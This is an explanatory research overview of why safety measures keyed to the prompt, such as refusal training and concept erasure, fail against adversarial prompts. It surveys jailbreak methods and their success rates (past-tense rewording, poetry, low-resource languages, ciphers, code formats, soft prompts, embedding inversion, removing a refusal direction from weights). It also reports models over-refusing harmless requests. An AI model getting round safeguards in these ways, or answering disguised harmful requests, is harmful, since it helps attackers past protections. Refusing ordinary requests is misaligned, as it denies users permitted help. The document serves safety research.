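# Safety measures keyed to the input or to the output, and why adversarial prompts get past them

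## What does it mean to key a safety measure to the input or to the output?

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to a prompt, the request that a user types. Developers train them on enormous collections of text and images, much of it from the internet, and the trained models can do things the developers don't want, such as explain how to commit a crime or copy a living painter's style. So developers add safety measures. For example, a chatbot declines such a request, or an image generator returns a generic landscape when the user asked for one in a particular painter's style.

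A safety measure is input-keyed if its training or trigger depends on the prompt, either its words or how the model represents them. It is output-keyed if its training or trigger depends on the response, either its content or the model's internal state while producing it. The difference matters because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. One explanation is that the usual measures are input-keyed, so they cover the wordings that came up in training but leave the model's ability to produce the content in place.

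Suppose a library runs a chatbot that has the full text of a new detective novel, and the librarians don't want it to reveal that the gardener is the murderer. A rule keyed to the input could decline any question containing "murderer" or "ending". A rule keyed to the output could withhold any answer that names the gardener as the culprit. Both rules work if a reader asks who the murderer is. But if a reader asks which character will need a good lawyer after the last chapter, the question contains neither word, so the input rule lets it through, while the output rule blocks the answer. The input rule also declines harmless questions, such as a parent asking whether the ending is too sad for a ten-year-old, which the output rule lets the chatbot answer. Under either rule the chatbot still has the novel, and a reader can get past the output rule by asking for the name in a simple code.

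### Tokens, embeddings and hidden representations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. For every token it looks up an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) whose values come from training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives the update at each layer in one line:

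$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$, called a hidden representation, is the vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $l$, and the embedding is the starting value $x_i^{(0)}$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

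Attention at position $i$ uses only that position and the ones before it. The hidden representations of the prompt are therefore fixed before the model starts its answer, while those at the answer's tokens depend on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Measurements at the tokens of the user's request are prompt-side, and measurements at the tokens of the answer are response-side. Response-side measurements draw on more information, but the attacker's text still reaches them through attention.

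Researchers can read some of what these vectors encode. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the hidden representations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse. They measured it at the marker tokens that chat software inserts between the user's request and the model's answer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, use a second direction, the harmfulness direction, which is taken at the last token of the request and tracks whether the model registers harm. Here, "registers" means only that the model's hidden representation lies far along this direction, and implies nothing about awareness.

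### How an image generator draws from a prompt

Most research on removing concepts from image generators uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and turns a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network generates a latent guided by those vectors.

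The text side begins much like a language model. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes how the prompt becomes tokens, the tokens become embeddings, and the encoder transforms the embeddings into a conditioning code that guides the image model. In training, the developers add random noise to the latent of a captioned image and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the encoded caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the current latent, a sampling procedure removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. After many rounds, the autoencoder turns the final latent into a picture.

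A prompt on its own steers this process only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised the usual remedy, which combines two predictions at every step:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_\lambda, c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda)$$

- $z_\lambda$ is the noisy latent, and $\lambda$ marks how far the denoising has got (it is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, so it rises as the picture clears).
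- $c$ is the encoded prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda, c)$ is the noise that the network, with weights $\theta$, predicts given the prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda)$ is the noise it predicts without a prompt.
- $w$ is the guidance strength, a number the user or developer chooses.
- $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the combined prediction, which the sampler uses to clean the latent.

One network supplies both predictions. Ho and Salimans, whose own models drew from class labels such as a breed of dog, replaced the label with an empty "null" token at random during training, so that the network also learned to predict noise without one. Stable Diffusion uses the same formula with an encoded prompt in the label's place. The formula is easier to read rearranged, as $\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda) + (1+w)\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda)]$. The bracket is the difference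 that the prompt makes. With $w = 0$ the model follows the prompt in the ordinary way, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the difference, which gives more faithful but less varied pictures. (Much of the erasure literature writes $\alpha$ for $1+w$.)

The prompt enters only through $c$. Someone who wants to block a concept can therefore change what the network predicts for certain values of $c$, or change the prompt-free prediction, which every prompt shares.

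### Sorting the measures

Refusal training means further training a language model on harmful requests paired with refusals as the right answer. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it as teaching the model to make a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, complying fully if the prompt is safe and declining if it is not.

Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. The methods vary a good deal, and some leave the weights alone and intervene only while the model draws. Kim and Qi give a general form for those that retrain the denoising network. In the notation above, and with $\epsilon_0$ for the original network, they minimise

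$$\left\| \epsilon_\theta(z, c_{\text{erase}}) - \epsilon_0(z, c_{\text{target}}) \right\|^2$$

If $c_{\text{erase}}$ encodes "Van Gogh" and $c_{\text{target}}$ encodes "artist", the retrained network learns to respond to "Van Gogh" as the original network responded to "artist". The expression directly constrains what the network does only with $c_{\text{erase}}$, and not with any other code, including one that no ordinary prompt would produce. *ACE* (2025) points out that existing methods rely on the concept's name in the text to trigger the guard, so in practice they fail when someone edits an image without naming the concept.

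Unlearning is more ambitious. It aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the strictest form as producing a model statistically the same as one retrained from scratch without that material. Much of what is called unlearning does not meet this standard. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from "behavioral suppression", which blocks an output but may leave the material's influence recoverable, and they add that a refusal alone does not establish removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) attributes much confusion in policy debates to people treating removal and suppression as interchangeable.

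Filters check what goes into and comes out of a model without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate filters on the prompt and the answer with a single "exchange" filter that reads the answer in light of the prompt. Anthropic made this change because an answer in code can look innocent without the prompt that set up the code. It also added probes, which are very small classifiers that read the guarded model's hidden representations as it writes.

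Safety measures differ in whether they check the prompt or the response, and in whether they check the surface text or a hidden representation.

| | Surface text | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Filters on the request | Refusal training; most concept erasure |
| Response | Filters on the answer; training that grades the finished answer | Circuit breakers; probes on the answer's tokens |

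Refusal training belongs in the right-hand column because the trained model does not check requests against a list of words. Whether it refuses depends on the hidden representations a request produces, which can be similar for two requests with no words in common. An input-keyed measure can therefore handle simple synonyms but still miss a request whose representation falls outside what training covered.

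Circuit breakers are the clearest case in the bottom right. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained language models so that the hidden representations associated with harmful answers turn into something unrelated, and the answer breaks down partway. They call refusal training "output-level supervision" because its training signal comes from the text the model writes, but it is input-keyed in the sense used here because the model learns to make a decision about the request.

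Some measures fit more than one row. An exchange filter checks both the prompt and the answer. The grader in OpenAI's newer training scores the answer's safety but is also given the prompt. Unlearning can fit any row, depending on which text or representations a given method trains against.

### Three kinds of test input

Researchers find out what a measure covers by looking for inputs that get around it. The kinds of input differ in how much access they require and in what a success proves.

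A reworded prompt is ordinary text, which a person could type, that disguises a request for forbidden content by using a fictional persona, phrasing the request more persuasively or spreading it over several turns. The attacker needs only black-box access, which any chatbot customer has. Chua and colleagues assume an attacker with this access, who can adapt the wording from turn to turn but cannot change the weights or the developer's standing instructions. Some attackers use a program to search for effective text, and some of these programs need a copy of the model.

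A soft prompt is an input made of freely chosen embedding vectors that need not correspond to any words. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) kept the model's weights frozen and numerically optimised only these vectors until the model began to answer as they wanted. This requires full access to the model, so it can be done with a downloaded open model but not through a service that accepts only text. Zou and colleagues, who tested their defence against soft inputs, call the attack unrealistically strong. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest using it to investigate what a model still contains. That use is more important for determining whether an ability survives a safety measure.

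Embedding inversion, the counterpart for image generators, searches for an input embedding that makes a fixed model produce a given concept. Gal and colleagues invented it for harmless uses, such as taking three to five photographs of a user's favourite toy and finding a single embedding that made the unchanged model reproduce it. They could then use the embedding as a new word in phrases such as "an oil painting of" the toy. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues applied the technique to models from which developers had erased a concept. Their attacker has the weights, knows the erasure method, can collect example images and has a fair amount of computing power, but may not alter the weights. Kim and Qi consider this kind of access rare in practice, which is true of commercial services but hardly of Stable Diffusion.

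The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output, but it is hard to decide which attempts count. Early studies counted every answer as a success unless it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues point out that phrase matching does not measure whether an answer is coherent or harmful, so they also had a second model judge the content. Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter test, in which language models graded each answer against a list of criteria and an answer counted as harmful only if it met at least half as many of them as an unguarded model's answer did.

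Attack success rates from different papers are rarely comparable, because the test set-up can change the rate as much as the attack does. Arditi and colleagues tested their own attack on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. It succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's default standing instructions and 79.9% without them. Schwinn and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 68.5% to 100% when they counted an attack on a request as successful if any of many tries worked.

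Researchers usually use a classifier to judge whether an image contains the erased concept. Pham and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each erased object and counted how many a standard image classifier recognised, while for painting styles they asked 50 people to rate the likeness. These results need to be compared with the unmodified model's. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a recognisable french horn 99.3% of the time but a recognisable cassette player only 6.4% of the time, so an attack that brings an erased object back to about 6% has fully recovered the cassette player but hardly recovered the horn. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is the share of pictures in which the classifier still finds the concept, so despite the name, a lower rate means better erasure.

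### The hypothesis and four predictions

Pham and colleagues suspected that concept erasure methods were doing "input filtering". Developers had tested the methods on the concept's name and some related prompts, but other prompts could still produce the concept. Yuan and colleagues similarly criticize refusal training because it "emphasizes when to refuse rather than what constitutes unsafe output". The combined hypothesis is that refusal training and concept erasure fail against adversarial prompts because they are keyed to the input, covering the wordings seen in training but leaving the ability itself in place.

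The hypothesis contains two claims, one about coverage and one about what remains in the model, and one could be true without the other. A measure might cover every sentence a person would ever type and still leave the ability intact. Only soft prompts and inverted embeddings would then get through. Four predictions follow from the hypothesis.

1. New inputs can recover blocked content with the weights unchanged. If the ability is still there, some input should reach it. A success is not quite proof, because an optimised vector carries information of its own and might supply what the model lacks. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found that inversion worked significantly worse on concepts that were poorly represented in a model's training data, including a class of handwritten digit that they had deliberately left out.

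2. The model registers harm in its answer even when it missed it in the request. A disguise can keep harm out of the request's wording, but an answer that is any use to the attacker has to contain the forbidden material in some form. Chua and colleagues report this pattern. If the response-side signal disappeared along with the prompt-side one, a measure that reads the answer's hidden representations would have nothing to work with.

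3. Input-keyed measures also misfire on harmless lookalike requests. This error is over-refusal, and the parent asking about the sad ending ran into it. *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, puts it down to "lexical overfitting": in safety training, a word like "killing" may have turned up almost only in unsafe requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds a related effect in hidden representations, where the harmless requests that a model refuses lie closer to incidental phrases from its harmful training examples than the ones it accepts. Researchers can test the prediction on a large scale, since one of the collections that *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts.

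4. Output-keyed measures withstand attacks they were never trained on. Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful answer is independent of the attack that elicits it, so a defence need only cover the harmful outputs and can ignore the endless ways of asking. How far that independence goes is an empirical matter, since attention carries the attacker's prompt into every token of the answer. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A defence also has to keep answering harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything withstands every attack.

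Other explanations for the same failures include that neural networks are generally weak against optimised inputs, that safety training shapes only the first few words of an answer, and that training a model to follow instructions conflicts with training it to refuse some of them.

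## Do language models refuse because of how a request is worded?

Researchers can test whether wording affects refusals, without looking inside a model, by asking it for the same thing in two different ways. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with o3, a 2025 reasoning model that the company had put through refusal training. They wrote two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other opens with a blunt demand to be told how to do it. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

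In the reasoning it wrote before each answer, o3 treated the engineering version as a pyrotechnics calculation and the blunt version as a request for help with an explosive or incendiary device, which OpenAI's policy forbids. The danger of the answer can't explain the difference. If anything, the engineering version asked for more, since it specified quantities that the blunt version left open.

Still, Yuan and colleagues chose this single pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The material is also common in fireworks, and the engineering version could have come from a display technician or a student. Yuan and colleagues class that version as "dual-use" and the blunt one as malicious, based on the prompt alone, and they concede that intent is "relatively subjective". A human expert who saw only the two texts might also have treated them differently. Larger studies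 try to change the form of a request while keeping its meaning fixed, which is hard to do.

### Changing the tense, the style or the phrasing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from a standard test collection as questions about how people did these things in the past. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, 1% of the direct requests succeeded. With 20 past-tense rewordings per request, at least one worked for 88% of the requests. The same method raised the success rate from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. GPT-4 judged these answers. With a stricter judge, the past-tense success rate on GPT-4o was 65%.

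With twenty tries, an attack has many opportunities to succeed by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, varying only the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). Even with the wording unchanged, the model switched between refusing and complying at least once on 32% of the prompts. But chance doesn't explain the result on GPT-4o, where a single past-tense attempt worked 57% of the time.

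Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired with refusals, and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. This is good evidence for the part of the hypothesis about coverage. The model already refused the test requests in the present tense, and training on other requests in the past tense was enough to make it refuse these in the past tense too. However, it also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2% of the data, it refused only 6% of these harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time.

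*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replicated the original finding. It used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, and their version of the past-tense attack succeeded 83.9% of the time on GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is a 2024 model, this provides little evidence about later ones.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of models from 2025, tested 25 models on 1,200 harmful requests, each written once in prose and once as a poem. The average success rate was 8.1% for prose and 43.1% for verse, but the gap varied widely by developer. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's. A large gap is not inevitable, since the rate rose only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's models and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. One of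 Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose.

The poetry figures probably overstate the effect of form alone. One model wrote all 1,200 poems, and the finished poems were checked only for whether they stayed in their hazard category, not for whether they still contained the same request. The judges could also mark an answer as unsafe for going along with a harmful request, even if it contained no usable instructions.

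Rewording has become much less effective against some newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasive rewordings, with a single try per attempt and no feedback from the model. An attempt succeeded only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful. The success rate was 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5, but 7.63% against Fable 5.1, so newer versions are not reliably more resistant to rewording. On Fable 5.1, a program that searched through many variations did only slightly better (8.75%).

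Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) controlled for meaning most carefully, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They prepared 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They gave the same texts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and used a separate model to judge whether each version kept the original intent.

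No rewording consistently produced more harmful answers than the original request. Only six of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and in five of those the rewording made harmful answers less common. In the sixth, putting the requests in Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 13.5%.

Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests drew a safe answer in their original form but a harmful one in at least one of the others, which these averages don't show. To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of the 370 requests five times to two of the models at temperature zero, and the safety verdict never changed. Drift in meaning also explains little of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to at least one form of 27.8% of the requests, and the figure was still 25.9% when the researchers counted only versions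 that kept the intent.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports the same kind of inconsistency across 10,000 prompts grouped into close paraphrases. Models accepted one phrasing and refused another from the same group, and stricter models were not always less consistent.

### Other languages, codes and formats

Translation once looked like the clearest case of a gap in coverage. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little text online. The English originals succeeded less than 1% of the time, while Zulu or Scots Gaelic versions succeeded nearly half the time. An attacker who combined several such languages succeeded about 79% of the time. For each language with more text online, the success rate was below 15%. These results are what we would expect if a model understood more languages than its refusals covered.

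That result no longer holds for translation alone. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. For comparison, they cite a 2023 test by Deng and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 83.5% of Kiswahili prompts from the same collection. Only 47 prompts passed the new test's check on translation quality, so differences of a few points between languages could easily be noise, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

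Longer conversations worked far better in the same study, but this was also true in English, where success rates ranged from 52.7% to 83.6%. Rates were lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models often produced irrelevant or garbled text. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates to poor machine translation rather than stronger safeguards. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and continued the conversation themselves, success in isiZulu rose from 49% to 62%, although some of that gain may come from people adapting to the model's replies.

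With ciphers, it is even harder to tell whether a model refused a request or failed to understand it. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, rewrites one set of harmful requests in 20 ways, including four ciphers. The model has to decode the request and then answer in the same code. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which reuses these rewritings, warns that a low compliance score under a cipher may mean that the model couldn't do the decoding. If the model answers in the wrong code, decoding its answer produces noise, which the judge scores as non-compliance. Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models tended to resist requests written as poems better than larger models from the same developer, perhaps because the smaller ones couldn't work out what the metaphors meant.

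Attacks that use structured formats have remained more effective. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models and grouped the attacks by how they present the request. Those that present it as code, a database query or an equation succeeded 66.0% of the time on average, compared with 39.3% for those that reword it in ordinary language. On GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model from late 2025, structured formats averaged 65.2%, while ciphers and other scrambling averaged 26.0%. Structured formats succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for download. Fang and colleagues suspect that commercial assistants are more vulnerable because developers optimise them to handle code and specifications reliably. However, the averages for structured formats and ordinary rewording are based on only three attacks each. A request to complete a program also gives the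 model a new task, so these attacks change more than the form of the request.

### Refusing harmless requests

*XSTest* tests the prediction about over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including ones with double meanings, figures of speech and video game violence. It pairs them with 200 harmful prompts that differ as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) has a counterpart about killing a person. A model that reacted only to the word "kill" would get one of the two wrong.

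Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open chat model in 2023, fully refused 38% of the harmless test prompts under its original standing instructions and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused most often when a prompt used alarming words in an explicitly safe setting, fully refusing 24 of 25 such prompts. Without the standing instructions, its full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless prompts, and most of those were questions about the private details of fictional characters, which can be asked without alarming words. Mistral 7B refused almost no harmless prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

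Newer models still make this error. Zhou and colleagues applied their rewordings to the XSTest prompts and found that models answered 6% to 18% of them in the original form but refused a reworded version. So rewording changed decisions in both directions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the approach with 580 prompts and labels the words in each that may trigger a refusal.

Text around the request can have a similar effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) put a supreme-court context in front of harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 9% to 56% on French prompts about sexual topics and from 13% to 54% on German prompts about violence. Qwen 3's refusal rate stayed near zero. Courts deal with violence and sexual offences every day, so the added context is, if anything, a reason to answer, and it's hard to see Llama's extra refusals as a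 sensible judgement about the user's intent.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces such errors to safety training. The researchers took harmful requests used in training and had GPT-4o remove the harmful part while keeping everything else. They call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into an office cabinet to steal documents becomes one about opening the cabinet legally. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger in steps, moving further from the original each time. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training refused these harmless requests, before and after the researchers trained it to refuse harmful ones.

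| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Rewording the requests had almost no effect on how often the model refused, as long as the content stayed the same. The model refused less often only when parts of the content were lost, and even then it refused nearly half the requests. Training seems to have linked refusal to whole situations, including their harmless parts, more than to particular words.

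Adding the right harmless examples to the training data partly undid this over-refusal. With about 22,000 ordinary requests in the training mix, the model refused 99.9% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts and 95.8% of a set of grade-school maths problems. With only 248 examples built from the triggers, these rates fell to 59.2% and 1.0%, but harmful requests from SORRY-Bench succeeded more often (8.0% instead of 1.4%). Alarming words can't explain why the model refused maths problems, so some of the over-refusal here must come from crude training. These figures come from small models and from counting stock refusal phrases, and commercial systems may behave differently.

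*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates training answers into a statement of refusal and an explanation, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Formulaic openings in these answers can also make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when they contain no explicit refusal.

### Keywords or apparent intent?

These results show that the decision to refuse depends on the prompt, but they don't show that models look for forbidden words, and several of them are evidence against it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated their experiment in the future tense, which leaves the subject of a request as recognisable as the past tense does. The success rate on GPT-4o was 61%, compared with 88% for the past tense, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 5%, compared with 53%. They suggest that a model may treat questions about the past as history, or that its training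 data contained more harmful requests about the future. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which extends the attack to models that handle images, found that mechanically swapping the verbs worked much less well than having a language model rewrite the whole request.

Refusals also depend on what a request asks the model to provide. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rewriting refused requests so that complying would mean providing something different. Of 265 rewritten requests, 263 got an answer every time, compared with about 29 expected from the originals' refusal rates. The rewriting also changed some of the words, but a filter triggered by the topic is very unlikely to have let almost all of the requests through.

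Wording does affect refusals to some extent. The past-tense attack worked less well for requests involving harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is because such requests contain more words that signal harm.

Language models judge what a request appears to be for, which they infer mostly from its wording. People do this too. A librarian asked how burglars used to open safes will probably point to the history shelf, but will hesitate if the reader wants to open a particular safe tonight. In *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 complied immediately with one harmful request presented as graduate-level research and another presented as network testing. These were two of only five conversations, too few to give a reliable rate, but both disguises could plausibly have fooled a person.

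Some rewordings also change what is being requested. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 91.9% of the paraphrases kept the original intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did, because some had become milder, more abstract questions. If a model gives a harmless answer to one of those, its refusal training hasn't failed.

This leaves two problems that call for different remedies. When the intent is plain and the model answers anyway, its training didn't cover that form of request, and more examples can help, as they did with the past tense. Zhou and colleagues' 5% to 13% is the best available estimate of how often this happens, although an attacker who chooses the wording deliberately should succeed more often than a translation program. More examples won't help much when the wording hides the intent. OpenAI's engineering request could come word for word from a fireworks technician or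 from someone planning an attack, and no reading of the prompt can tell them apart. A measure applied to the answer can at least be based on how dangerous the information is.

A model can also give a harmful answer after identifying the request as potentially harmful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried the past-tense attack on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The attack succeeded on 78% of the requests, though the answers were often less specific. In the successful cases, the summaries of the model's reasoning typically mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past.

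## Does the model register harm that it fails to refuse?

Many chat models, unlike o1-preview, don't write out reasoning before they answer, so researchers look in the hidden representations for signs that a model registered harm it didn't refuse. A jailbreak might keep the model from registering the harm at all. Or the model might register the harm and still not refuse, in which case a monitor that reads the hidden representations could catch it.

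### Finding a direction by subtracting averages

For a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, the difference of averages that gives a direction is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the hidden representation after layer $l$ at position $i$ of prompt $p$. Prompts differ in length, so researchers count the position from a landmark such as the last token of the request. Each combination of layer and position gives its own direction. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a vector $\hat r$ of length 1, and the dot product $x \cdot \hat r$ measures how far a new prompt's representation $x$ lies along that direction.

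Suppose hidden representations had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests land at (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 5), and two harmless ones land at (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). The readings are 6.6 and 6.2 for the harmful requests and 1.6 and 1.2 for the harmless ones. A disguised harmful request that lands at (4, 0) has a reading of 2.4, so along this direction it looks much like a harmless one.

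Researchers can also test whether the direction affects refusal by editing the representation while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless request at (2, 0) moves it to (5, 4), where one of the harmful requests was. To remove the direction from (5, 4), they subtract 6.2 times (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.28, −0.96). The reading is now zero, and everything perpendicular to the direction is unchanged. If the model starts or stops refusing after such an edit, the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

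Subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets, including vocabulary. In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked such directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published snapshots from every stage. They scored each direction by the chance that a random harmful prompt has a higher reading than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Even the earliest snapshots, when the model had learned almost nothing, scored about 0.9. When a language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The finished model still scored well on the reworded prompts, so it had learned something beyond vocabulary. A high score on the original prompts alone would not have shown this.

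### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction at every layer and marker token after the request. They then tested the effects of removing and adding each candidate on separate prompts, and kept the one that worked best for both. Removing this one direction at all layers and positions largely disabled refusal on 100 new harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

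The direction can also be removed permanently by changing the weights so that no layer can write along it. This cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters and required no examples of harmful answers. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad knowledge test before the change and 79.8% after it. The edit can't have taught the models how to do anything harmful, so they must already have had the ability. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis's claim that refusal training leaves the ability in place, although a jailbreak, unlike this edit, changes only the prompt.

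Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial suffix, a jailbreak made of apparent gibberish that a search program finds and the attacker adds after the request. They gave 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, each alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. The refusal reading stayed high with the random text, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. They then looked at the eight attention heads (units that work in parallel within attention) that contributed most to the reading. These heads normally attended to the tokens of the request, but their attention shifted to the suffix when it was added, even though the full request was still in the prompt.

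This result comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, since they found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these meanings. They had found that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the marker tokens that normally follow the request. Those tokens seemed to matter for refusal, so they compared the last token of the request with the last marker token before the answer.

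Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harm and refusal are hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected plainly worded harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, these exceptions grouped by harm, with the harmful requests that the model answered close to the harmful ones that it refused. At the last marker token, they grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the same harmful requests were now close to harmless ones that it answered. The model has the whole request available at both tokens.

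In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. Yet adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a request to make a cake, the answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

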